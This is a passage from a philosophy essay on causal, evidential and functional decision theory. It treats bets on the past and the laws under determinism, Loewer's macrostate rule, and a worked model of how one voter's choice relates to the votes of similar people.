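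Loewer explains in a note that he holds the macrostate fixed because it is a natural limit on the information people can get. This brings him closer than one might expect to philosophers who think that what counts as fixed depends on the standpoint of the person deliberating. Huw Price holds that we think of causes as coming before effects because we deliberate with knowledge of the past and not of the future. He and Brad Weslake have argued that explanations of the direction of causation should start from this feature of deliberation.

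In *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) extend Price's view by arguing that the standpoint also depends on what an agent can detect and move, because that affects how it divides the world into variables. They describe a very simple agent with sensors, devices for acting on the world, and a learning machine that models how the two are correlated. The agent needs a supply of energy and gives off heat, so it can exist only where entropy is increasing. They claim that it must therefore deliberate in the direction of increasing entropy.

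The usual objection, pressed by the philosopher James Woodward, is that this makes causation too subjective. Evans and colleagues reply that agents with the same limitations will agree about what causes what, whether or not they are human. This reply is fair when a whole kind of creature shares the limitation. Neither the voter nor anyone else in the queue can see individual molecules, for example. Her ignorance of how her neighbour voted is different, because the neighbour's ballot is already in the box and anyone could read it. Under Loewer's rule, that ballot stays fixed even though she hasn't seen it.

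If our limits were different, what is open would be different too. A creature that could see every particle in the voter's brain would find only one vote compatible with what it saw. It could still suppose that she voted for Archer, but not while holding fixed everything it could see. I think this makes Price's and Loewer's views easier to combine than they first seem. The starting state of the universe helps explain why creatures like us have records of the past and not of the future, and our limits explain why we hold only the macrostate fixed.

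### When the visible state already settles the decision

The following argument relies only on Loewer's definition of an open decision and some facts about how digital computers work. Loewer doesn't discuss digital computers in his paper on the second law, so the argument is not his.

A computer's output depends on its program, its input and the bits in its memory. Engineers design the hardware so that finer detail doesn't matter. A memory cell might store a bit as a charge made up of many electrons, and the circuit treats a wide range of charges as the same bit. The bits are stable, and anyone with the right equipment can read them, so any useful definition of the visible facts would include them. But holding the bits fixed also fixes the output.

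Suppose such a machine fills in a ballot and its program leads it to vote for Boyd. All 1,000 microstates compatible with its macrostate lead to Boyd, so a vote for Archer is not an option for it, and $P(B \mid M \land \text{Archer})$ is undefined because computing it would mean dividing by zero. If we include more microstates, we may eventually find a few in which a stray particle flips a bit and the machine votes for Archer. The rule then gives an answer, but only for a machine with a hardware fault. The most likely consequence might be that someone repairs the machine, which does not help anyone who wants to know what an Archer vote would lead to.

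There are two ways around this. If the machine takes some of its input from a physical source of noise, the fine detail matters again and both votes can be open. Otherwise we can follow Heitmann and go back to a branch-point, which for an ordinary program may be when somebody was still writing it. But then we are supposing that the programmer decided differently, which may also change every later copy of the program.

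People differ from the machine only in degree. If the voter is so set on Boyd that only one microstate in a billion leads her to vote for Archer, that microstate probably involves a freak event in her brain, and conditioning on it is little better than conditioning on a hardware fault. Loewer's rule works best for someone who is wavering, when nothing visible determines her choice. Neuroscience would have to establish how many human decisions are like this.

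Someone else can also close off her decision by making the fine detail of her brain visible. Suppose the scanner reads her brain before she has decided, calculates that she will choose Boyd, and lights the blue lamp. The macrostate of her brain has not changed and is still compatible with either vote. But the macrostate of the world now includes a lit blue lamp, so unless the scanner has made a mistake, it is compatible only with a vote for Boyd.

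## Test the choice with bets on the past and on the laws

Even under Loewer's rule, one fact about 1900 varies with the voter's decision, namely whether the world was then in a state that leads to a vote for Archer. Normally nobody cares about it, but Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory (EDT), gives people a reason to care by offering bets on it. His bets are a good test of any rule about what to hold fixed, because someone who follows a bad rule will take a bet that she can see she will lose.

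### A bet on the past

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) contains both a bet on the past and a bet on the laws. In his draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billie offers Suzie a choice between two bets. Both concern the proposition $P$ that the past state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2.

| | $P$ is true | $P$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins \$10 | loses \$1 |
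| Bet 2 | wins \$1 | loses \$10 |

Suzie believes in what the draft calls soft determinism. She is free to take either bet, but at every past time there was a cause that determined which one she would take.

If she follows causal decision theory (CDT) and holds the past fixed, the probability of $P$ is the same number $p$ whichever bet she considers. Then

$$U(\text{Bet 1}) = 10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1, \qquad U(\text{Bet 2}) = p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10.$$

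Bet 1 comes out \$9 ahead of Bet 2 whatever $p$ is. But if she takes Bet 1, then the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so $P$ is false and she loses \$1. If she takes Bet 2, $P$ is true and she wins \$1, so nobody ever wins or loses \$10. Under EDT she compares losing \$1 with winning \$1 and takes Bet 2, which Ahmed thinks is clearly right. Kment agrees in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* and compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

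The argument for Bet 1 has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it is much weaker here. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who has looked inside the opaque box always advises taking both. Suppose Suzie has a friend who knows the whole past and all the laws. Whether $P$ is true or false, this friend can see that Bet 1 has the better payoff, so she would advise taking it. But if $P$ is true, she also knows that Suzie won't take it. So $P$ is false for everyone who follows her advice, and they all lose a dollar.

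In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz traces the problem to the idea that we should hold fixed everything outside our causal control. That includes the past and the laws, but under determinism they can't both stay fixed while the choice varies.

### A bet on the laws

Holding the past fixed and letting a small miracle break the laws causes a different problem when the bet is about the laws themselves. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe Ahmed's case, in which a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a certain system of deterministic laws, $L$, governs the universe. She has good evidence for $L$ and is confident that it is true. In her conclusion she can either endorse $L$ or deny it, and she cares only about being right.

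| | $L$ is true | $L$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse $L$ | 1 | 0 |
| Deny $L$ | 0 | 1 |

She should obviously endorse it. But suppose that $L$ is true and that she evaluates her options by imagining small miracles. If she is going to endorse $L$, denying it would have taken a miracle that broke $L$, so $L$ would have been false and her denial right. If she is going to deny $L$, endorsing it would also have taken such a miracle, so her endorsement would have been wrong.

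Suppose that she is 90% confident in $L$ and 90% likely to endorse it, that the two are independent, and that if $L$ is false, it would be false whatever she did.

| | Probability | Would endorsing be right? | Would denying be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ true, she will endorse it | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| $L$ true, she will deny it | 0.09 | No | No |
| $L$ false | 0.10 | No | Yes |

Endorsing is worth 0.81 and denying is worth 0.91, so under CDT with small miracles she should deny a theory that she thinks is 90% likely to be true. The gap is always 0.1, the probability that $L$ is false, however likely she is to endorse. Denying can never come out worse, because it would be right whenever endorsing would be right.

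This is the predicament of Dorr's Frank with explicit payoffs. In *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), Ahmed argues that CDT can avoid the problem only if it is modified in a way that entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true. He suggests rejecting CDT instead.

### Letting the past differ

Dorr evaluates counterfactuals by keeping the laws fixed and letting the past differ very slightly. On this approach, if Suzie had taken Bet 1, the past would have been one that led to her taking it, so she would have lost a dollar. If the scientist had denied $L$, $L$ would still have been true, so she would have been wrong. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz points out that a version of CDT using Dorr's counterfactuals therefore agrees with Ahmed's recommendations on both bets.

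But Kment shows that Billie can still get the dollar by rewording the bet. The new proposition is that the state the world was *actually* in yesterday at noon, together with the laws, leads Suzie to take Bet 2. On Dorr's view, if she had chosen differently, yesterday's state would have been slightly different. But the new proposition is about the actual state, and the laws would have been the same, so whether that state leads to Bet 2 doesn't vary with her choice. Bet 1 is again \$9 better whether the proposition is true or false, and she again loses a dollar by taking it.

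Suzie would hardly notice the difference between the two propositions if Billie read them aloud. It's hard to believe that she should take Bet 2 on one wording and Bet 1 on the other, when the wording doesn't change either bet's guaranteed result.

Williamson and Sandgren object to Dorr's approach with a case about history. A scientist is confident that the universe was once in a certain exact state and convinced that determinism is true. Suppose she affirms that the universe was in that state, and she is right. On Dorr's view, if she had denied it, the past would have been different and her denial would also have been true. She therefore does no worse by denying something she firmly believes.

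Dorr has a partial answer, because on his view the trouble arises only for claims about an exact microstate. The scientist can safely endorse the claim that the early universe was hot, or that dinosaurs lived in Montana. Williamson and Sandgren reply that far-fetched cases still count, since the argument for CDT itself rests on Newcomb's problem, which is also far-fetched. Kment's reworded bet is the more serious difficulty, because Suzie can bet on what yesterday's microstate leads to without describing it.

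### What the macrostate rule recommends

Loewer's rule, which holds only the macrostate fixed, also gives the right answer to Billie's original bet. Suppose that 1,000 microstates fit the visible state of the world just as Suzie decides, and that she takes each bet in 500 of them. All 500 Bet 1 microstates evolved from pasts that lead to Bet 1, and all 500 Bet 2 microstates from pasts that lead to Bet 2. So

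$$P(P \mid M \land \text{Bet 1}) = 0, \qquad P(P \mid M \land \text{Bet 2}) = 1,$$

and the bets are worth −1 and 1. Suzie knows nothing about the microscopic past except that it causes whatever she chooses, and that is enough. The control over the past that seemed so idle in the voter's case is worth \$2 here.

The scientist isn't sure what the laws are, so we can apply the rule separately under each system of laws she takes seriously and weight each result by her confidence in that system. $L$ still holds when we suppose that she denies it, so she should endorse $L$.

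Billie's reworded bet is harder. If "the state the world was actually in" names one exact microstate, the laws alone settle whether that state leads to Bet 2. The probability that it does is either 1 or 0, and it is the same whichever decision Suzie supposes. She doesn't know which value is correct, so she has to average over the two possibilities, and Bet 1 comes out \$9 ahead again. To get the right answer, she has to treat her choice as evidence about which microstate is actual, which EDT requires but Loewer's rule as it stands does not.

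### Two answers that no single method of supposing can give

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that changing the rule for counterfactuals can't give causal decision theorists everything they want. He considers every theory on which you evaluate an option by supposing that you take it, which gives you new probabilities for possible worlds, and then using those probabilities to average how good the worlds are. EDT and the familiar versions of CDT all work this way.

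Suppose you think that some deterministic laws $L$ are more likely to be true than not, and you can either raise your hand or leave it down. Let $R$ be the claim that the world in 1900 was in a state that, given $L$, leads you to raise your hand. Elga presents two decisions you might face with these beliefs.

- Raising your hand endorses $L$ and leaving it down denies $L$, and you care only about being right. You should raise it.
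- You get a large prize if $R$ is true, and a small prize for leaving your hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with $R$ in place of the money in the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist should say that you ought to leave it down.

If $L$ holds, $R$ must be true if you raise your hand and false if you don't. The theory can assign any values to the other probabilities.

| | $R$ and $L$ | $R$, not $L$ | $L$, not $R$ | Neither |
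|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | $a$ | $b$ | 0 | $c$ |
| Supposing you leave it down | 0 | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ |

Endorsing $L$ is better only if $L$ is more probable on the supposition that you endorse it than its negation is on the supposition that you deny it, so $a > d + f$. For leaving your hand down to be better in the other decision, however small the small prize is compared with the large one, $R$ must be at least as probable with your hand down as with it up, so $a + b \le d$. Then $a \le d \le d + f$, which contradicts the first requirement.

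We also can't hold both the past and the laws fixed in the sense of leaving their probabilities alone. If $R$ has the same probability whichever act you suppose, then $d = a + b$. If $L$ does too, then $e = a$, and $a$ is your probability for $L$. Since each row adds up to 1,

$$1 = d + e + f = 2a + b + f \ge 2a,$$

so $a$ is at most a half. Nobody who thinks $L$ more likely than not can do it.

Someone who uses small miracles gives up endorsing $L$. Someone who uses EDT, Dorr's approach or Loewer's instead gives up the two-boxer's answer about 1900. Elga suggests that defenders of these approaches could call this tolerable because only a person with very eccentric values would care what state the world was in then. Caring about that state for its own sake is very eccentric, but Billie's bets give anyone who likes money a stake in it.

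Elga mentions one other way out, which is to hold the laws fixed when the bet is about the laws and the past fixed when it is about the past. We would then need a rule for decisions that involve both the laws and the past, and it isn't obvious what that rule would be. Elga finds all the claims in his proof attractive and doesn't choose between them.

### Keeping both, in a world that couldn't exist

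Williamson and Sandgren, like Gallow, want to hold both the past and the laws fixed. They propose doing this with impossible worlds, following Daniel Nolan. When the scientist imagines denying $L$, she imagines a world with the actual past and laws in which she does what they rule out. Elga's proof doesn't apply, because it assumes that all the worlds we average over are possible.

Once we allow one impossibility, we have to exclude others. In a world where the scientist both endorses and denies $L$, for example, her endorsement would still be right, and she could conclude that denying $L$ does no harm. Williamson and Sandgren therefore say that a world is less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains. The closest world contains only the impossibility that lets her act differently, and everything afterwards is as normal as possible. Endorsing $L$ would then be right exactly when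 $L$ is true, so she endorses it.

Williamson and Sandgren offer an alternative for people who dislike impossible worlds: reading the scientist's paper as a claim about the laws of the actual world. If she had acted differently, a miracle would have occurred in some other world, but that doesn't affect what the laws are in this one. If someone insists that the bet isn't about the actual world in this sense, Williamson and Sandgren deny that it is a genuine decision, because how her acts lead to outcomes would depend on how she acts.

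Holding the laws and the past this firmly fixed brings back the problem with Suzie, since $P$ no longer varies with her choice and Bet 1 is again better by \$9. It also creates new absurdities. Suppose you are offered a bet on whether you will take that very bet. Taking it loses you \$10, because its \$100 prize is due only if you don't take it, and turning it down pays nothing. If we hold fixed whether you actually take the bet, CDT recommends taking it whenever you think the chance that you will is below about 91%.

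Williamson and Sandgren deal with these cases by adding a rule from an earlier paper of theirs, which ignores any outcome that you know would violate the laws. Let $K$ range over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on your acts, and let $V_a$ stand for the cases in which doing $a$ would break the laws. Then

$$U(a) = \sum_K P(K \mid \neg V_a)\, U(a \land K).$$

Suzie knows that taking Bet 1 while $P$ is true would break the laws, so she drops the \$10 prize from Bet 1, which is then worth −\$1. She also drops the \$10 loss from Bet 2, which is then worth \$1. The scientist doesn't know whether $L$ is compatible with her endorsing it, so she drops no outcomes and endorses $L$. If a physicist proved to her that $L$ determines that she won't endorse it, she would drop the outcome in which she endorses $L$ and is right, and she would deny $L$ instead.

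This gets both of Ahmed's bets right, but Kment objects that it takes two unrelated repairs and still fails when we add a coin. Suppose a coin landed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. The first option wins \$1 if $P$ is true *or* the coin landed heads, and the second wins \$1 if $P$ is true *and* the coin landed tails. As before, $P$ says that the past leads you to take the second option. If you take the first option, $P$ is certainly false, so you win only with heads, 40% of the time. If you take the second, $P$ is true, so you win with tails, 60% of the time. But winning and losing are both compatible with the laws under each option, so there is no outcome to drop. The rule therefore values the options at $0.6p + 0.4$ and $0.6p$, where $p$ is the probability of $P$, and recommends the first, even though people who take it win less often.

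Williamson and Sandgren could probably answer this by dividing the cases more finely, so that "$P$ is true and the coin landed heads" is a separate hypothesis. We could then drop the cases where $P$ is true from the first option and those where it is false from the second, which gives the correct 0.4 and 0.6. But their hypotheses are supposed to describe only how the things you care about depend on your acts, and someone who cares only about the dollar has no reason to distinguish winning because of $P$ from winning because of the coin.

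### Mixing the two theories

Kment proposes a single principle to cover all of these cases. You should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. Write $\Diamond a$ for this assumption, and $Det$ for the claim that the unaffected facts determine whether you do $a$. Then

$$U(a) = P(Det \mid \Diamond a)\, EU_{\text{EDT}}(a \mid Det) + P(\neg Det \mid \Diamond a)\, EU_{\text{CDT}}(a \mid \neg Det).$$

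So the right theory is EDT if you are sure that unaffected facts determine your act, CDT if you are sure that they don't, and a weighted average of the two otherwise. If determinism holds, an act is compatible with the past and the laws only if you perform it. Assuming that the act is compatible with them then amounts to assuming that you perform it, which is why the theory becomes EDT.

Suzie is certain of determinism, so she gets −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2. She also takes Bet 2 when the bet is reworded, and she chooses correctly in the coin case. The scientist endorses $L$ as long as its probability doesn't depend on which of her acts the unaffected facts allow.

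When the probability does depend on that, the results are stranger. Kment imagines three blackboards, exactly one of which carries a true message. The first message, which has a 60% chance of being true, is that $L$ holds and that $L$ and the past determine you to deny $L$. The second, at 10%, is that $L$ holds and that $L$ and the past determine you to endorse $L$. The third, at 30%, is that $L$ is false and the laws leave your act to chance. To evaluate endorsing $L$, Kment rules out the first message, because if it were true you couldn't endorse $L$. That leaves 10% for $L$ and 30% against, so endorsing is right with probability $1/4$. To evaluate denying $L$, he rules out the second message, because if it were true you would have to endorse $L$. That leaves 60% for $L$ and 30% against, so denying is right with probability $1/3$. He concludes that you should deny $L$ even though you are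 70% confident that it is true.

Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because a message on which you can't perform an act is irrelevant to whether you should perform it. But Elga would count it as the wrong answer to a bet on the laws. If you set the chance of endorsing in the third message at one in seven, as Kment does, your choice is also no evidence about whether $L$ is true. Under EDT you would endorse $L$ and be right 70% of the time.

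Another objection to the theory is that it makes ordinary decisions depend heavily on people's beliefs about determinism. In Newcomb's problem, suppose you think that the predictor is 99% accurate and that the million is as likely to be there as not. If you are certain that the past gives your eventual choice a 99.99% chance without quite determining it, taking one box is worth \$500,000 and taking both is worth \$501,000. If you become certain that the past determines your choice, the values change to \$990,000 and \$11,000. Kment replies that this sudden change isn't surprising, because the relevant probabilities are calculated on the assumption that each act is compatible with the unaffected facts, and they change suddenly too. That explains the change but doesn't make it easier to accept. The theory has a worse consequence for the smoker whose gene causes both the craving and the cancer.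 Unless she has a tickle defence, it implies that she should give up a harmless pleasure if she is certain of determinism, but carry on smoking if she is certain that nothing determines her act.

### Denying that there is a choice

James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, accepts Bet 1 in a version of Suzie's case where she is very confident of the deterministic laws but not certain. According to Kment, Joyce holds that if those laws are true, only one bet is compatible with them and the past, so Suzie has no real choice. She should therefore consider only the possibility that the laws are false, in which case either bet is open to her whatever the past was like, and Bet 1 pays \$9 more. Elga stresses that Joyce's view is more nuanced than a flat denial that Suzie has a decision to make. On Elga's reading, Joyce's most important claim is that the dominance argument for two-boxing doesn't apply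 to a case like this.

The reply comes close to the incompatibilism that Ahmed said CDT would need. Kment objects that the past and the laws might determine someone's act by determining that she makes a genuine decision to perform it. He also finds it unclear what advice the reply offers someone who is certain of determinism, since she would have no possibilities left to consider.

Applied to the other table, the same reasoning would lead the scientist to consider only the possibility that $L$ is false, and so to deny $L$. Kment makes a similar point with much higher stakes. Suppose you are almost sure of determinism. One option pays \$1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses \$1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays \$1 if it is false. If you ignore the possibility of determinism on the grounds that it would leave you no choice, you will take the second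 option and almost certainly lose \$1,000,000.

### Causes or counterfactuals?

Ahmed objects to using Dorr's counterfactuals in decision theory on the ground that the dependence they describe isn't causal. A theory that counts such dependence may therefore no longer be a causal decision theory. The philosopher Brian Hedden would not see this as a problem. He argued in 2023 that decision theory should use counterfactuals and drop talk of causes, and that the resulting theory is different from CDT and better.

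Hedden's reason is unrelated to determinism. Suppose you want a window broken, and somebody has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the breakage, so a theory that favors acts that cause good results seems to recommend it. Counterfactuals correctly count against throwing, because the window would break whether or not you threw, and throwing takes effort. Kment argues against choosing acts by the value of what they cause, using a similar case in which two people have buttons that improve the world.

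In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow replies that Hedden has misunderstood what is causal about CDT. Gallow distinguishes causing something from having an influence over whether it happens. If you throw, you cause the window to break and are responsible for it, but you have no influence over whether it breaks. Gallow argues that CDT has always been about influence, which concerns what is under your control. Its founders occasionally wrote as if it were about causing things, but their formulas were counterfactual or, in Brian Skyrms's case, had a counterfactual version that he accepted.

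Those formulas differ mainly in how much they assume about what would have happened. The simplest requires a definite outcome for each act, which is too much if you are considering a bet on a coin that hasn't been tossed. Suppose the bet costs \$100 and pays \$1 on heads. If neither "you would lose \$99" nor "you would lose \$100" is true, both have probability zero, and the formula gives this terrible bet a value of zero. Lewis required only a definite *chance* of each outcome. Joyce thought even this was sometimes too much, since there may be no fact about how likely it is that a child you never had would have become a dentist. Hedden prefers the simplest formula, but the alternatives he suggests are close to what Lewis and Joyce had already proposed. So Gallow seems right that the disagreement is mostly about the name.

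How we read the counterfactuals matters more for the bets than the name does. Gallow insists on a causal reading. He says that if he came to believe the laws or the distant past would have been different on this reading, he would conclude that people influence them. So anyone who defends Bet 2 with Dorr's counterfactuals has to either accept that Suzie influences the past or follow Hedden in not requiring the dependence to be causal.

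Gallow rejects both of those counterfactuals. On his view, $L$ would still have been true if the scientist had denied it, so he can tell her to endorse it. But for the same reason, the past would still have been as it was if Suzie had chosen differently. Unless he adds something like Williamson and Sandgren's rule about impossible outcomes, he seems committed to recommending Bet 1, which loses Suzie a dollar.

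## Work out what similar people would have done: the vote in numbers

Boyd's lead of 613 includes the protest votes of the voter and of the 3,000 people who reasoned much as she did. Without these 3,001 ballots, Archer would be ahead by 2,388. If $k$ of the 3,001 vote for Archer and the rest for Boyd, Archer's lead is

$$2388 + k - (3001 - k) = 2k - 613,$$

so he wins if at least 307 of them vote for him. The voter can supply one of those votes herself. The rules for building a counterfactual disagree about how many of the others she should imagine coming with her.

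### Two votes or a thousand

If everything outside her stays exactly as it was, no one else's vote changes with hers. Then $k = 1$ and the margin shrinks by 2, to 611, as it did with surgery on her ballot or her brain. Lewis's small miracle gives the same result, since only her neurons misfire.

Under Loewer's rule, the margin should still change by about 2. The rule lets the fine detail of other people's brains vary along with hers, so the strangers who haven't voted yet could change their minds too. But it holds the macrostate fixed, including the leaflets, the forecast and any visible sign of how annoyed each person is. Given all that, there is no obvious reason why the fine detail of her brain should match that of a brain across town. The margin should also change by about 2 on Dorr's view, since the strangers would have no reason to join her if the past were imperceptibly different.

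Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a very different number. If 500 of the 3,000 follow exactly her procedure and it returns "Archer", 501 people vote for him, the margin moves by 1,002, and he wins by 389. If only 305 others followed it, the margin would move by 612 and Boyd would win by one vote. Who would have won therefore depends on how many people follow her procedure, and nobody knows how to count them.

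Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* discusses an election that one candidate loses by 50,220 votes to 50,833, also a margin of 613. On the causal count, one more vote for the loser would have made it 50,221, or 50,222 if casting that vote had caused one other person to vote the same way. The causal count also has an odd consequence in close elections. If an election ends 8,001 to 8,000, each of the 8,001 can say that she swung the result on her own, but if it ends 8,003 to 8,000, nobody can. This seems strange only if we expect the voters' shares of influence to add up to one election. The 8,001 claims are all true because each answers a separate question about what would have happened if one ballot had been changed.

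### When the others are only similar

The third way to hold the outside fixed was to keep only what the voter has observed. She hasn't seen how the other 3,000 voted, so if she supposes that she votes for Archer, she can treat that vote as evidence of how they voted. The forecast is also an observation, and it complicates this inference because it already accounts for people like her. We assume for now that she hasn't read it.

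We can use a simple model to calculate how strong the evidence is. Each person in the group, including her, votes for Archer with the same probability $\theta$, independently of the others given $\theta$. She doesn't know $\theta$, and her uncertainty about it follows a Beta distribution, with density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and mean $a/(a+b)$. Larger values of $a$ and $b$ mean she is more confident about $\theta$. If both are 1, every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, which is called the uniform prior.

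Now she supposes that she votes for Archer. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the density by $\theta$, the probability of that vote, and get a Beta distribution with $a + 1$ in place of $a$. If she supposes that she votes for Boyd, we multiply by $1 - \theta$ and get $b + 1$ in place of $b$. So the probability that any particular stranger votes for Archer is

$$\frac{a+1}{a+b+1} \ \text{ if she votes for Archer, and } \ \frac{a}{a+b+1} \ \text{ if she votes for Boyd.}$$

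The difference is $1/(a+b+1)$. With $N$ strangers whose votes she hasn't seen, she expects $N/(a+b+1)$ more of them to vote for Archer. Each of those votes takes one from Boyd and gives one to Archer, so the expected margin moves by a further

$$\frac{2N}{a+b+1}$$

on top of the 2 from her own ballot. With a uniform prior and 3,000 strangers, she expects 2,000 of them to vote for Archer if she does and 1,000 if she doesn't. That makes an additional shift of 2,000.

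The fraction $1/(a+b+1)$ is also the correlation between any two votes in the group. Under a uniform prior, the correlation between strangers is therefore one third, which is very high. If the correlation were 0.01, the additional shift would be 60. The correlation could also be higher than a third, for example if past elections show that this group nearly always votes as a block but switches between parties unpredictably. A Beta distribution with $a = b = 0.1$ describes this quite well, because it puts most of its weight near 0 and near 1. The additional shift is then 5,000, close to the 6,000 we would get if every stranger were certain to vote as she did.

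### Why seeing votes removes the correlation

Suppose she has already seen the votes of 100 similar people in a neighbouring district, 50 for each candidate. Updating the uniform prior on these votes makes $a$ and $b$ both 51, and the additional shift falls from 2,000 to $6000/103$, or about 58. This number depends only on how many votes she has seen, not on how they were split.

| Similar votes she has seen elsewhere | Additional shift from 3,000 unseen votes |
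|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| 10 | 462 |
| 100 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 6 |

She can learn about the strangers from her vote only by learning about $\theta$. Her vote is the only evidence she has at first, but after 100 other votes it is one piece of evidence among 101. If she knew $\theta$ exactly, the strangers' votes would be like tosses of a coin whose bias she knew. She still wouldn't know how any of them had voted, but her own vote would give her no further evidence about it.

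The shift disappears even faster if the votes she sees are those of the 3,000, because fewer are left to learn about. After officials have counted $n$ of them, the shift is $2(3000-n)/(n+3)$. Halfway through the count it is about 2, the same as the effect of her own ballot, and once she knows every vote it is 0. So when she starts to wonder on election night, after the count is over, this rule gives the same answer as the causal one. The FDT figure of 1,002 doesn't shrink, because it comes from what the 500 share with her and not from what she has yet to find out.

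Newcomb's problem has the same feature. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) discusses a game-show story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes. The story was meant to show two-boxers losing money. Neal points out that she knows what nearly all philosophy students do, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. She learns nothing new about the box from her choice, so evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends taking both.

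To restore the conflict between the theories, Neal supposes that the student has just begun her studies and hasn't heard what her classmates think. If she considers herself typical, she can treat her own choice as a sign of what most philosophy students would do. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may not consider herself typical. The same doubt applies to the voter. The Beta model treats her as one more draw from the group of 3,001, but the more she knows about what sets her apart, the less reason she has to treat herself that way.

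### More votes and a better chance of winning

An expected shift of 2,000 is more than three times Boyd's lead, so it may look as though her vote decides the election. It doesn't, even under EDT. Suppose she knows that Archer leads by 2,388 among everyone outside her group, and otherwise has the uniform prior. The probability that Archer wins is

$$1 - \frac{306 \times 307}{3001 \times 3002} \approx 0.99 \ \text{ if she votes for Archer,}$$

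$$\frac{2694 \times 2695}{3001 \times 3002} \approx 0.81 \ \text{ if she votes for Boyd.}$$

Archer needs only 307 votes from the group, and for most values of $\theta$ he gets them anyway. So a shift of 2,000 votes raises his chance of winning by only 18 percentage points.

A smaller shift can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how close she expects the result to be. Archer needs a tenth of the group's votes to win. After she has seen 100 similar votes split evenly, the additional shift is 58 votes, which barely changes his chance of winning because she already expects about half the group to vote for him. If only 10 of those 100 votes were for Archer, the additional shift is still 58 votes, but she expects him to get only slightly more than a tenth, so her vote raises his chance of winning by about 12 percentage points.

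Under causal decision theory (CDT), her ballot also has some chance of deciding the election, which happens if exactly 306 of the other 3,000 vote for Archer. Under the uniform prior, every number from 0 to 3,000 is equally likely, so the chance is 1 in 3,001. If an Archer victory is worth between about 5.4 and 3,001 times as much to her as the satisfaction of a protest vote, EDT recommends voting for Archer and CDT recommends the protest.

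### A reason to vote or only good news

Political scientists usually ask whether to vote at all. In the standard calculus of voting, you should vote if $pB > C$, where $p$ is the probability that your vote decides the election, $B$ is how much better things would be if your candidate won, and $C$ is the trouble of going to the polls. In a large election, $p$ is tiny, so hardly anybody would vote if people cared only about their own interests, yet millions of people do vote.

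The political scientist Robert Grafstein offered an evidential explanation of this in 1991. According to Wikisum's *Grafstein*, part of an archive of old student notes on political science, his complaint about the standard calculus is that it wants an individual's act to have a causal effect on the outcome. An evidential theory replaces $p$ with

$$P(\text{my candidate wins} \mid \text{I vote}) - P(\text{my candidate wins} \mid \text{I stay at home}),$$

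which also counts what my choice suggests about people like me. Grafstein has since written a chapter called "Newcomb's Problem is Everyone's Problem". In University of Georgia's *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote*, he says that the problem "isn't an esoteric issue" and names voting as the most notable of the ordinary decisions it bears on. But a theory of turnout can correctly describe how people think without showing that they think well.

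A story in *Newcomb's Paradox of Voting* separates the two kinds of reason. FiveThirtyEight's election forecasters have found one American whose behaviour predicts the result 99% of the time. Her voting predicts a win for the Yellow Party, which she supports, and her staying at home predicts a win for the Purple Party. It is 5:35 on election day, and the polls close at six. It is raining hard, and she has a pizza on the way. She doesn't live in a swing state and nearly everyone else has already voted, so her vote has practically no chance of affecting the result. But if she stays at home, she can be almost certain that Purple has won.

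Defenders of CDT say that by voting she would only be avoiding bad news. Whatever makes millions of people like her vote also makes her vote, like the gene in the smoking problem, and her voting doesn't change that cause. Neal agrees, and thinks voting is closer to an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, which he devised because everyday causal intuitions apply to it more clearly. He concludes that, on the usual assumptions, not voting is the right choice, as taking both boxes is. He adds that those assumptions rule out most people's actual motives for voting.

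The tickle defence applies here too, because a voter's knowledge of her own motives weakens the evidence her vote gives her about others. If the woman on the couch knows she is staying home because of the pizza, her choice is weak evidence about the tens of millions who haven't ordered one. Suppose the protest voter turned against Archer because a canvasser let her cat out. Once she takes this into account, her vote is poor evidence about voters who had no such incident. If the leaflets, which everyone received, turned her against Archer, her annoyance is some evidence about the others. But she can feel this annoyance before she votes, so her vote may give her no further evidence.

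*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, which defends voting on evidential grounds, considers the objection that a voter already has so much other evidence that her own choice adds nothing. It replies that many elections are still uncertain on the day, even after all the polls, and that more information can strengthen the correlation. A voter might notice that her candidate has won every election in which she has voted, or read a poll showing that other people are weighing the same considerations she is.

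The second reply is right, but the Beta model shows its limits. Her vote becomes more informative when she learns that the members of a group tend to move together, which makes $a + b$ smaller, and less informative when she learns which way they are moving, which makes $a + b$ larger. People usually learn both at once from polls and past results. For evidential voting to have much force, she has to know that others share her tendencies but know very little about what those tendencies are, right up to the moment of choice. That seems possible for someone who is badly torn, but not for most people who vote the same way every time.

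The best argument for counting the others is that people who reason only about the effects of their own ballots predictably bring about results they could have avoided together. All 3,001 preferred Archer and would gladly have given up their protest to get Archer, but they got Boyd. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* compares this to the complaint that two-boxers end up poor. A causal decision theorist can reply that any one of the 3,001 who had switched on her own would have lost her protest and still got Boyd, and that the group needed a way to make a deal. This is true, but 3,001 strangers rarely have one, and the question was what each of them should do without it.

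### Choosing for everyone who reasons the same way

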